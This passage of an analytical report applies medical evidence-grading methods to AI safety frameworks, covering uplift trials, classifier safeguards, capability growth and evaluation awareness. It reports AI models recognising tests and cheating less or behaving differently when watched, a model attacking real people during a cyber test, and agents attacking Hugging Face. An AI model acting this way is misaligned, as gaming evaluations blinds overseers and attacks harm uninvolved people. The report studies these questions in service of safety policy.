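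| Risk of bias | No change | Down 1: some people alternated between conditions, and some found questions online | No change: experts did not know who had used AI | Down 1: relies partly on what participants happened to mention |
| Inconsistency | No change: one large trial | No change: AI helped on seven of eight sets | No change: one study | No change: too few studies to tell |
| Indirectness | Down 1: models from 2025, and volunteers with no wish to do harm | Down 1: same reasons | Down 1: one model and one scenario | Down 2: older models, or a different kind of weapon |
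| Imprecision | Down 2: only nine people finished | No change | Down 1: fewer than 50 people in each group | No change: already at the lowest level |
| Publication bias | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Certainty** | **Very low** | **Low** | **Low** | **Very low** |

Another panel could defend different ratings. It might raise the rating for computer tasks to moderate because the effect was large. It would have less reason to raise the rating for laboratory tasks, because the evidence showed no clear dose effect. In the one task where the researchers could check, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

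The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on uplift mixed. Rating each outcome separately makes the evidence look less contradictory. AI clearly helped novices answer questions, but nobody has shown that it helped them finish laboratory work.

The laboratory result is also weaker reassurance than it may seem. Active Site had planned for 19 percent of the control group to finish, but only 6.6 percent did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters were wrong about how many people would finish, but the trial cannot rule out their prediction that AI would raise the success rate by a factor of 2.25, which lies within its confidence interval.

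### From help to attacks

There is less evidence on safeguards. Active Site ran its trial with the models' safety classifiers turned off, so the trial did not test whether classifiers work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The paper's abstract says they "reported little difficulty", but some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it. The study also used models from 2025, and companies have since improved their classifiers.

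Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, has the only before-and-after comparison. The model gave material uplift for radiological weapons, so Amazon changed the model's training and content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging evidence that safeguards can work, but the initial test found no material uplift in biology, so the retest could not show whether safeguards would remove it there.

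In a better trial, researchers would randomly assign novices to a current model with its safeguards, the same model without them, or the internet alone. All participants would get harmless tasks that trigger the safeguards in the same way as dangerous ones. A panel would also want to know how often the safeguards blocked legitimate researchers. Such a trial is possible, though building realistic but harmless tasks would take care.

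A trial cannot test the last link, from help to attacks. Letting participants carry out an attack would be unethical, and attacks are too rare to measure in a trial of realistic size. If access to a model doubled a person's chance of carrying out an attack from one in a million to two in a million, researchers would need more than 20 million people in each group to detect the change reliably.

Gupta and colleagues asked experts to estimate how likely each plan was to succeed. For biological plans made with AI, the experts' lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6 percent. This figure is based on opinions about written plans in an exercise, and the researchers describe such estimates as projections. It does not account for how many people would try, whether they would give up, or whether the police would notice them first.

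The panel would therefore have no rating to give for attacks. It could report that it found no studies of that outcome and explain what it assumed instead. Since attacks are the critical outcome, a good rating for computer tasks must not be used as the rating for the whole question. GRADE's rule of taking the lowest rating among the critical outcomes is most useful here, because a company might otherwise put its best-supported result in the summary.

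### Would every rating be low?

One objection to grading is that a scale is of little use if nearly everything falls at the bottom. The worked example supports this objection, and so does *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, the GRADE-style review of AI systems, which rated no comparison above low. Executives probably already know that the science is young, and they learn nothing more from reading "very low" beside every safeguard.

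But she can use the reasons for a rating to decide what to do next. The laboratory trial lost two levels for imprecision, which a larger trial could fix. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, making the whole trial roughly four times the size of Active Site's. Under the stricter threshold in the trial guidelines, they would need about 540 in each group. The original trial cost $1.9 million. The co-author writing for METR reports that most of the costs were fixed and that finding skilled staff was a greater obstacle than money.

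Indirectness needs a different remedy. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give better advice on the same work, so a larger trial of the old models would not show what current ones can do. The METR post suggests running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run in between. More trials would not reduce the uncertainty about attacks. A panel that separated these reasons would know which uncertainty it could reduce by funding more trials.

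Ratings also vary more if raters ask whether an effect crosses a useful threshold. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range leaves open whether AI helped, but it is much better evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple novices' chances. A panel might have moderate certainty in that narrower claim. A company with a threshold of "meaningful help" would need to define how much help that is before a panel could rate the evidence against it.

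The objection is strongest for choices between safeguards. Suppose a company has only described one classifier, while an independent laboratory has shown in a blind test that another stops most novices. A panel asking how far each one reduces attacks would have no studies of either. GRADE would separate them on the intermediate outcome of how much help novices get, but a company with dozens of safeguards is unlikely to have a trial of each.

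The *R-BED* levels are more practical here. The first classifier would be "present" and the second "verified", and a reader could see the difference without knowing the rate of attacks. A safety framework could use levels like these for individual safeguards and keep GRADE-style ratings for the few questions its thresholds depend on, such as whether a model helps novices at all.

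## Does evidence about AI systems stay valid long enough?

A certainty rating describes the evidence on the day a panel assigns it. In medicine most ratings stay useful for years, because a drug is the same molecule in every trial and patients' bodies respond in broadly similar ways. This is why WHO's reviewers could combine four trials of baricitinib into one estimate, and a fifth trial would make it more precise. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the next study of the same question is often about a different system.

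### Why results about AI expire

Changing the model can alter an experiment's result even when everything else stays the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests how far a trial of the older model would have understated the help available from the newer one.

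The same model can also become more capable after testing if people give it better tools, better prompts or more time to reason. OpenAI's Astra, for example, would have looked less dangerous in a test without suitable tools and access.

Evidence about safeguards can also go out of date because people try to defeat them. A classifier may block every known trick one month and fail the next, after someone finds a new trick and shares it online. The developer may then repair the classifier, so its measured effectiveness can go up as well as down. Bacteria similarly evolve resistance to antibiotics, though they usually take longer.

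Outsiders often cannot tell whether a result still holds, because the developer has most of the data. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report. More access helps, but does not always settle the question. When METR examined in October 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

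Reassuring findings about AI systems tend to go out of date first, and a company that wants to release a model relies on them most. If testers show that a model can help a novice make a virus, that stays true of the model, and later models can probably do it too. If they show that it cannot, better tools or the next release may overturn the finding within months. Similarly, evidence that a safeguard fails holds until the developer fixes it, but one new trick can overturn evidence that it works.

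### How fast AI abilities are growing

METR measures the pace of change with time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

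The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the true doubling time could also differ from the estimate, but this possible bias remains untested.

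Doublings of the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measure also concerns software, so a doubling of the time horizon does not mean that the danger from biological weapons has doubled.

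Keeping the measurements current is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours, and that this work alone could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every few months, the new tasks may soon be too easy as well.

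### Models that recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation.

Drug trials have no close parallel, because a molecule cannot behave differently when it is being studied, although the people in the trial can. Researchers call this change in people's behavior the Hawthorne effect, after an American factory where output reportedly rose while investigators studied the workers. Patients may take their tablets more reliably when they know a nurse will count them, and some people have high blood pressure in a clinic but not at home.

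Clinical trials can handle most effects of observation because researchers observe both groups in the same way. If neither patients nor staff know who is getting the drug, these effects should be similar in both groups and largely cancel out in the comparison. A gap remains between the trial and ordinary life, where patients are not monitored as closely. A safety test of an AI model usually has no comparison group that is free of observation, and the testers are trying to measure the model's behaviour itself. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer match than patients because their software detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only then. However, Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

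A model can notice a test without changing its behavior, so the 96 percent figure does not show that AISI's results were wrong. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

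Two experiments suggest that the direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. peralice did the work in a few days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had flaws, so its good record on the tempting tasks may make it look better behaved than it is.

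OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong had the largest gaps.

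A panel therefore cannot simply subtract a few points from every test score, but it can treat good and bad results differently. During a cybersecurity test by AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised a test deserves less weight.

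Findings about test awareness go out of date too. Only four days before the Fable 5.2 experiment, peralice had published a post on how models often keep cheating when a test is obvious. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. Companies could rely more on monitoring models in real use, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

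### Living guidelines

Medicine uses living guidelines when evidence changes quickly. Their developers keep searching for studies and revise individual recommendations when new results could change them, instead of waiting years to revisit the document.

WHO's guideline on drugs for COVID-19 is the best-known case. The first version appeared on 2 September 2020, eleven weeks after the announcement that the corticosteroid dexamethasone had reduced deaths in RECOVERY, a large British trial. In November WHO advised against the antiviral remdesivir for hospital patients, five weeks after releasing results from its own Solidarity trial that showed little or no effect on deaths. By mid-September 2022 WHO had published twelve versions of the guideline, about one every two months.

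The panel's advice on sotrovimab, an antibody treatment, is the most useful example for AI. In January 2022 the panel conditionally recommended it for patients with mild illness who were at high risk of ending up in hospital. Eight months later it strongly recommended against it. The virus had changed, and laboratory tests showed that sotrovimab had lost much of its ability to neutralise the Omicron variants then spreading. The panel acted without waiting for a new trial to show that patients no longer benefited. An AI panel would need the same freedom to withdraw a reassuring finding once there were good signs that it no longer applied.

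Clinical guidelines typically go more than two years between updates, according to *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026). In the reviews they draw on, more than a year often passes between searching for studies and publishing the results, according to *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (Yang, 2026).

METR's estimate shows what such delays would mean for AI. The number of doublings in a period is its length in months divided by 3.6, and each doubling multiplies the time horizon by two. This table assumes that the November rate continues:

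| Time between updates | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| One year | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| Three months | 0.8 | About 1.8 times |

If the doubling time were 10 percent longer or shorter, the growth over two years would be about 67-fold or 170-fold. Either way, a guideline based on models that could do one-hour tasks would still be in force when models could do tasks that take people weeks. With updates every three months, the guideline would be less than one doubling behind. That is still a large change for a rule based on a test score, but the panel could notice that the test has become too easy.

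Yang would end a living review if the evidence became conclusive, the topic stopped mattering to decisions, a year went by without new studies, or the money ran out. For AI safety, lack of money seems the most likely reason, given the cost of new tests.

### Using AI to speed up reviews

AI can already do much of the routine work in a medical review. Lin and colleagues built GUIDE, a system in which AI agents draft the clinical question, search for studies, extract the data and rate certainty with GRADE. Experts check the main judgements and settle cases where two agents give different answers. The team tested it on 12 sets of evidence from eye guidelines by NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England's health service. A set took 162 minutes on average, including 47 minutes of expert work. GUIDE's certainty ratings matched NICE's 86 percent of the time, and its recommendations matched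 92 percent of the time.

These figures come from favourable conditions, because the researchers tested each step separately with NICE's own materials, so a mistake in one step could not affect the next. GUIDE missed about 11 percent of the studies that NICE had included. Its remaining data extraction errors were all missing numbers, which it did not flag because it alerted experts only when its agents' outputs differed. In a live update of advice on lenses for cataract patients, the result did not differ significantly from that of an update by people alone, but this does not show that the two were equally good.

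Without the experts and the agents that checked the work, agreement on certainty fell to 69 percent. That version used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so newer models may do better. A panel that relied on the figure today would be using old evidence without updating it, which living guidelines are supposed to prevent.

Other tools have a less consistent record. Yang found 24 studies of AI or partly automated tools in living reviews, and only three showed that the tools saved effort. In nine studies, the tools found an average of 96 percent of the relevant papers. Precision, the share of selected papers that were relevant, ranged from 0.2 to 100 percent. At 0.2 percent, a reviewer would have to read 500 selected papers to find a relevant one. The search for Yang's living review ended in April 2025, many months before the journal published it.

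These tools may not help much with AI safety. GUIDE searched through 25,744 records for its 12 questions, while a panel on safeguards against biological weapons would have only a few large studies, which it could read in a day. Much of the other evidence is in company reports and blog posts, which do not follow the standard format of a medical trial, or in files that no search can reach.

New studies are the greater need, and COVID-19 medicine offers a model for those too. In the RECOVERY and Solidarity platform trials, the organisers kept the same hospitals and procedures and added or dropped drugs as results came in. An AI version could keep its tasks, staff and laboratory and add new models as companies released them. METR's pilot already does part of this by keeping the task fixed and varying the model. A permanent trial would avoid much of the delay in setting up each study, though the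 tasks would eventually become too easy.

### Which rules can outlast a model

A rule can survive a new generation of models if it does not depend on what a particular model can do. The classification below is illustrative:

| Rule | What it depends on | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | Whether developers detect them | Yes |
| Publish the evidence and the reasons for each change | The developer's willingness or legal duty to disclose | Yes |
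| Reassess after a new model, new tools or a new way around a safeguard | Whether someone is watching for these events | Yes |
| A threshold stated as a real outcome, such as meaningful help to novices | An agreed meaning and a way to measure it | Probably, with revisions |
| A threshold stated as a score on a named test | How hard the test is, and whether models recognise it | No |
| A fixed safety margin or limit on training compute | How fast developers improve models, and by what methods | No |

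Anthropic's revisions fit this pattern. The company dropped its fixed safety margin and the tests it had specified in advance, adjusted its threshold for automated research, and kept its public log of changes.

A company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, so it would be better for the framework to state each threshold as an outcome. The current tests and scores could go in an annex that a standing panel revises every few months. Critics could then see whether the company had changed its limit or only its way of measuring.

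A procedure can also remain valid while the interval it sets becomes too long. California requires companies to review their frameworks once a year, which is enough time for more than three doublings at METR's rate. Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months, enough time for about one to two doublings.

Someone also has to decide what happens when evidence expires. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, list "temporal validity", meaning that evidence is still current, among six properties that evidence about an AI system needs. They would allow a decision only if

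confidence in the decision, given the evidence > the confidence required for that decision.

The organisation sets the required level of confidence in advance, and sets it higher where lives are at stake. Confidence falls as evidence goes out of date. The paper does not give a rate for this decline, and it treats confidence more as a concept than as a number that anyone can yet calculate. It lists what the organisation can do when confidence is too low: gather more evidence, postpone the decision, add other controls, or accept that it cannot yet justify the decision.

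A safety framework could make findings about a model lapse by default when the company releases a stronger one. Suppose a company has relaxed a safeguard because a trial found that its model gave novices no meaningful help. When the stronger model came out, the safeguard would return until somebody repeated the trial. If the finding stayed in force instead, the company would have little reason to pay for another trial.

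## Can firm rules rest on weak evidence?

When a finding expires, a company still has to decide what to do until somebody repeats the study. It may have to impose or drop a safeguard on weak evidence. Much medical guidance is based on little except expert opinion, though many people assume that medicine would not allow firm advice on such weak evidence.

### How much medical advice has strong support

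Cardiologists have run many large trials, so their guidelines should be among the best supported. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, counted how many recommendations in US and European cardiology guidelines had each level of evidence behind them:

| Level of evidence | US guidelines (2,930 recommendations) | European guidelines (3,399 recommendations) |
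|---|---|---|
| A: several randomised trials, or one large one | 8.5 percent | 14.2 percent |
| B: one randomised trial, or observational studies | 50.0 percent | 31.0 percent |
| C: expert opinion only | 41.5 percent | 54.8 percent |

Firm recommendations had only slightly better evidence. Of the 1,272 US recommendations that told doctors they should do something, 14.2 percent had level A evidence. The evidence had not improved with time either. Across 16 US guidelines that replaced an earlier edition, the median share of level A recommendations fell from 11.7 percent to 9.0 percent. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a later review of guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that 46 percent of recommendations relied solely on expert opinion, while 49 percent were strong. Diabetes care has better support. Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues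 (2023), in *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence*, found high-quality evidence behind 29 percent of the 471 recommendations in the main American guideline, and expert opinion alone behind 21 percent.

Guideline writers disagree about when a strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. The American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendation and Level of Evidence* (2019) allows strong recommendations based on level C evidence. The association reasons that many important questions do not suit trials, and that doctors may still agree clearly that a test or treatment works. GRADE is stricter. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) still reserves strong recommendations on weak evidence for special circumstances. The reason, according to Lima and colleagues, is that a panel unsure how much a treatment helps or harms can seldom be confident that the help outweighs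 the harm.

Both sides therefore accept some firm advice based on weak evidence. They disagree about how often it is justified and whether the panel must give readers a special reason for it.

### From certainty to a recommendation

GRADE panels move from evidence to advice by answering a list of questions in writing, called an evidence-to-decision framework. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) sets out twelve questions for a panel that advises on behalf of a whole population. The panel asks how serious the problem is, how large the good and bad effects of an option are, how certain the evidence about them is, how much people value each outcome, and whether the good outweighs the bad. It also asks what the option costs, how certain that figure is, whether the benefit is worth the cost, how the option affects inequality, whether the people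 concerned would accept it, and whether it is feasible.

Their main example is patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Many of them take warfarin, which prevents strokes but requires frequent blood tests. A panel considered whether they should switch to a newer drug, dabigatran. In a large trial, about 34 of every 1,000 patients on warfarin had a stroke or a similar clot within two years, and 11 fewer did on dabigatran. Dabigatran may also have caused four more heart attacks. The panel had only moderate certainty in the main results, because patients on warfarin knew what they were taking. Dabigatran would cost an extra €30 million a year for 66,000 patients, or about €450 each.

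The panel conditionally recommended switching to dabigatran only for patients whose warfarin was not working well despite regular use. For patients doing well on warfarin, it conditionally recommended against switching. Despite moderate certainty in the evidence, the panel did not make a strong recommendation, because the cost was high and it was unsure about rare side effects. The panel had also chosen to judge the question from the health system's point of view. A panel advising individual patients with good insurance might have favoured dabigatran more widely, since those patients would pay little and avoid the blood tests.

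An AI panel would also have to choose whose viewpoint to take. A classifier that turns away paying customers looks worse to the company, which loses revenue, than to the public, who bear most of the risk of an attack. Companies' frameworks seldom state whose gains and losses they count.

### Five exceptions

GRADE's handbook describes five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation despite low or very low certainty. In each, the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong. The AI examples in this table are illustrative and do not come from a published source.

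| Situation | Strong recommendation | Medical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening danger, with weak evidence that a treatment helps | For the treatment | Amphotericin for a fungal infection that has spread through the body. It is more toxic than the alternative but may save more lives | Shutting down AI agents that are attacking another company |
| Uncertain benefit, but certain harm or high cost | Against the option | Head-to-toe scans to look for cancer | Blocking every question about virology |
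| Two options seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy or surgery for a stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria | Choosing the classifier that blocks far fewer legitimate researchers |
| Two options certainly work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Against the riskier one | ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in women who are planning a pregnancy | Running a hacking test with internet access when an isolated test measures the ability just as well |
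| Possible catastrophic harm | Against the option | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer, because it may help the cancer to spread | Releasing a model that might help novices make biological weapons, without safeguards |

The two comparisons between equally effective options could be the easiest for AI developers to use, because neither requires estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A company can find out within days whether an isolated hacking test gives the same scores as a connected one. If the scores match, even weak evidence that the connected test is dangerous is enough for a firm rule against it.

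The exception for life-threatening danger fits emergencies. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. Nobody would need a controlled trial to justify switching them off. But most rules in a safety framework concern dangers that have not yet appeared. Doctors know from earlier patients that someone with a fungal infection throughout the body is likely to die without treatment, while a company about to release a model has no such record to rely on.

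### Possible catastrophic harm

The exception for possible catastrophic harm seems to suit safety frameworks, which mostly exist to prevent catastrophes, but GRADE's experts have described its scope in different ways. In the handbook, it applies when strong evidence shows that an option has modest benefits and weak evidence suggests that it could be catastrophic. Guyatt's own table, in *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* on the guideline-writing platform MAGICapp, allows any level of certainty about the benefits and lets their size vary. A frontier model might have very large benefits, for instance in medical research, in which case the handbook's version would not apply. Guyatt's version could, but it would also cover many more decisions.

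The recommendation can also depend on how the panel words the question. Suppose it asks whether a company should pause development. The benefit of a pause is uncertain and its harm is clear, so the panel could use the exception for cases where harm is certain to recommend strongly against pausing. If it asks instead whether the company should continue development, it could cite possible catastrophic harm and recommend strongly against continuing. Doctors have this problem less often because they usually compare a treatment with existing care. In AI, people disagree about whether stopping or continuing is the default.

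Even with an agreed question, the panel needs some idea of how likely the harm is. A simple calculation shows why. A safeguard is worth its cost if

chance of an attack × share of that risk removed × damage > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose that classifiers cost society $50 million a year, including the research they block, and would halve the risk of an attack that did $100 billion of damage. They would be worth the money if the yearly chance of such an attack without them were above 1 in 1,000. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 100 would be firmly in favour, and one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would be firmly against. These figures are invented, but experts on AI can easily disagree by this much, and low-certainty evidence will not settle the disagreement. By contrast, doctors who worry about testosterone can follow patients and count how many cancers spread.

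If the possible damage is large enough, the calculation supports almost any restriction, so a panel that may always imagine a worse disaster can justify whatever it already wanted to do. With damage of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the same classifiers would be worthwhile even if the yearly chance of disaster were one in a million, and nobody could show that the real chance is lower. A pause that cost $50 billion a year and halved the risk would be worthwhile at a yearly chance of one in a thousand.

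Waiting can cause harm too. A man with prostate cancer who goes without testosterone loses some muscle and bone strength. If a company holds back a model that finds security flaws, defenders go without it, and attackers may be using a rival's model in the meantime. When both choices might end in catastrophe, the exception applies to both, so the panel can't use it to choose between them.

The test of regret helps narrow the exception. If a classifier turns out to be useless, a company can loosen it within days, and the mistake will have wasted some researchers' time. But the company may never recover from a long pause that its competitors ignored. The panel should also have some evidence that the harm is possible. For biological attacks, which nobody has been able to study, it would have to base the exception on what is known about the help models give novices.

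### How panels use the exceptions

Strong recommendations based on weak evidence are called discordant, and medical panels often make them without any of these reasons. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) examined 1,434 cardiology recommendations from the two US heart organisations and 1,094 recommendations from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. These organisations label some recommendations as evidence-based and others as consensus-based, mostly using consensus when evidence is thin. The study compared the two kinds where the evidence was of low quality. Two reviewers also judged whether each discordant recommendation fitted one of GRADE's five situations.

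| Recommendations on low-quality evidence | Consensus | Evidence based | Odds ratio (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology: strong | 115 of 200 (58 percent) | 117 of 304 (38 percent) | 2.1 (1.5 to 3.1) |
| Cardiology: strong, and none of the five situations applied | 111 of 200 (56 percent) | 95 of 304 (31 percent) | 2.6 (1.7 to 3.7) |
| Oncology: strong | 92 of 292 (32 percent) | 30 of 112 (27 percent) | 2.9 (1.1 to 7.8) |
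| Oncology: strong, and none of the five situations applied | 72 of 292 (25 percent) | 10 of 112 (9 percent) | 5.1 (1.6 to 16.0) |

The cardiology result is more reliable than the oncology result. In oncology, the raw percentages for strong recommendations are close together and would give an odds ratio of only about 1.3. The figure of 2.9 comes from a statistical model that accounts for similarity between recommendations in the same guideline, and its confidence interval is very wide.

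Across both fields, the reviewers could justify only 66 of the 354 discordant recommendations, or 19 percent. Yao and colleagues suspect that panels are less disciplined when they can label a recommendation "consensus". The study cannot prove this, since panels that use consensus may also face different kinds of questions. Recommendations labelled evidence-based had the same problem. In cardiology, 31 percent of those that relied on low-quality evidence were strong without a good reason.

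Some of these recommendations may be less worrying than they appear from the numbers. For example, the reviewers counted as unjustified a recommendation that doctors work out each patient's risk before heart valve surgery, but few people would want a trial to test that advice. GRADE has a separate category, the good practice statement, for advice with so much indirect support that a formal grade would add nothing. Yao and colleagues did not look for such statements among the recommendations they counted.

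*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in Ireland's national guidelines. The eight that used GRADE contained 202 recommendations, of which 151 were strong. Of the strong ones, 96 were discordant, including 18 with no studies behind them. The researchers set those 18 aside and tried to match the other 78 to the five situations. They matched 55 according to the paper's text, although its table adds up to 57. Most of the matches were life-threatening situations, as expected when half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies. None involved possible catastrophic harm, so these guidelines give no examples of the exception AI companies would need most.

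None of the eight guidelines mentioned any of the five situations. The researchers supplied the reasons afterwards and could not know whether the panels had thought of them. Most of the 23 recommendations they could not match concerned local procedures, such as which organisation is responsible for a task.

Training in the method seems to make a large difference. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, compared guidelines by the GRADE working group or its two leaders with Chinese guidelines on traditional medicine. One of the five situations justified 91 of 104 discordant recommendations (88 percent) in the GRADE group's guidelines, compared with 19 of 504 (4 percent) in the traditional medicine guidelines. The GRADE experts also had little good evidence. Of their 864 graded recommendations,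 700 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, and they made 85 percent of those conditional.

### What this means for frameworks written by consensus

By the standards of these studies, every company's safety framework is a consensus document. Company staff discuss the evidence and agree on rules, and nobody requires the firmness of a rule to match the certainty of the evidence. The cardiology figures suggest that such a group will often write firm rules without a good reason, and that it will lean towards action. Of the strong consensus recommendations on weak evidence, 98 percent were in favour of doing something, compared with 81 percent of the evidence-based ones. Doctors tend to favour treatment, and the equivalent in an AI company might be adding a visible safeguard that nobody has tested, or going ahead with a release.

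Panels have understandable reasons for making firm recommendations. Chong and colleagues cite research in which panel members feared that readers would ignore conditional advice, or wanted to meet the needs of health ministries. The fear has some basis, because countries have adopted WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. An AI company's safety staff might likewise worry that executives would treat conditional recommendations as optional.

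A simple remedy would be for the framework to name the exception that justifies each firm rule based on weak evidence when the rule is written. Critics could then argue about whether that exception applies. The framework could treat procedural rules as good practice statements instead. Nobody needs a trial to show that a company should keep a log of serious incidents or name the person who decides on a release, and grading the evidence for such rules "very low" would make sensible duties look doubtful.

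### A rule for misuse safeguards

The question in the earlier example was whether safeguards such as classifiers stop novices from getting serious help with biological weapons. Suppose better trials have raised the certainty to low. The panel now has to decide, from the public's point of view, whether developers should use classifiers on a model that might give such help or release it without them. The judgements below are illustrative.

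| Question | Judgement | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the problem a priority? | Yes: an attack could kill many people | Favours a strong one |
| How large are the benefits? | Possibly very large, but unmeasured for attacks | Favours classifiers |
| How large are the harms? | Some legitimate researchers and students get no answer | Slightly against classifiers |
| How certain is the evidence of effects? | Low | Favours a conditional one |
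| How much do people value each outcome? | Most would probably accept some blocked questions to prevent mass deaths, though biologists may differ | Unclear without a survey |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Probably | Favours classifiers |
| What do classifiers cost? | Computing power and staff | Slightly against classifiers |
| How certain are the costs? | Developers know them, but the panel may not | Favours a conditional one |
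| Are classifiers worth their cost? | It depends on the disputed chance of an attack | Favours a conditional one |
| Who gains and loses? | Well-known institutions may get exemptions more easily than small ones | Calls for fair rules on exemptions |
| Will people accept them? | Several developers already use them | Favours classifiers |
| Can developers carry this out? | Yes on their own servers, but users can remove classifiers from a model whose weights are public | Limits the rule to some models |

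A lack of evidence about people's values would not disqualify the AI panel. In Gao and colleagues' study, even the GRADE experts had such evidence for only 39 percent of their recommendations. They stated their assumptions, and an AI panel could do the same.

Most of the answers favour classifiers, but several point to a conditional recommendation. The panel would need an exception to make a strong one. Here are both versions, in the form that Alonso-Coello and colleagues use for clinical advice.

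> The panel recommends against releasing a model that may give novices meaningful help with biological weapons unless classifiers block that help (strong recommendation, low certainty evidence). Release without classifiers could lead to catastrophic harm, and the panel values avoiding a small chance of mass deaths much more than saving researchers' time. Developers can quickly loosen the classifiers if trials show they do not help.

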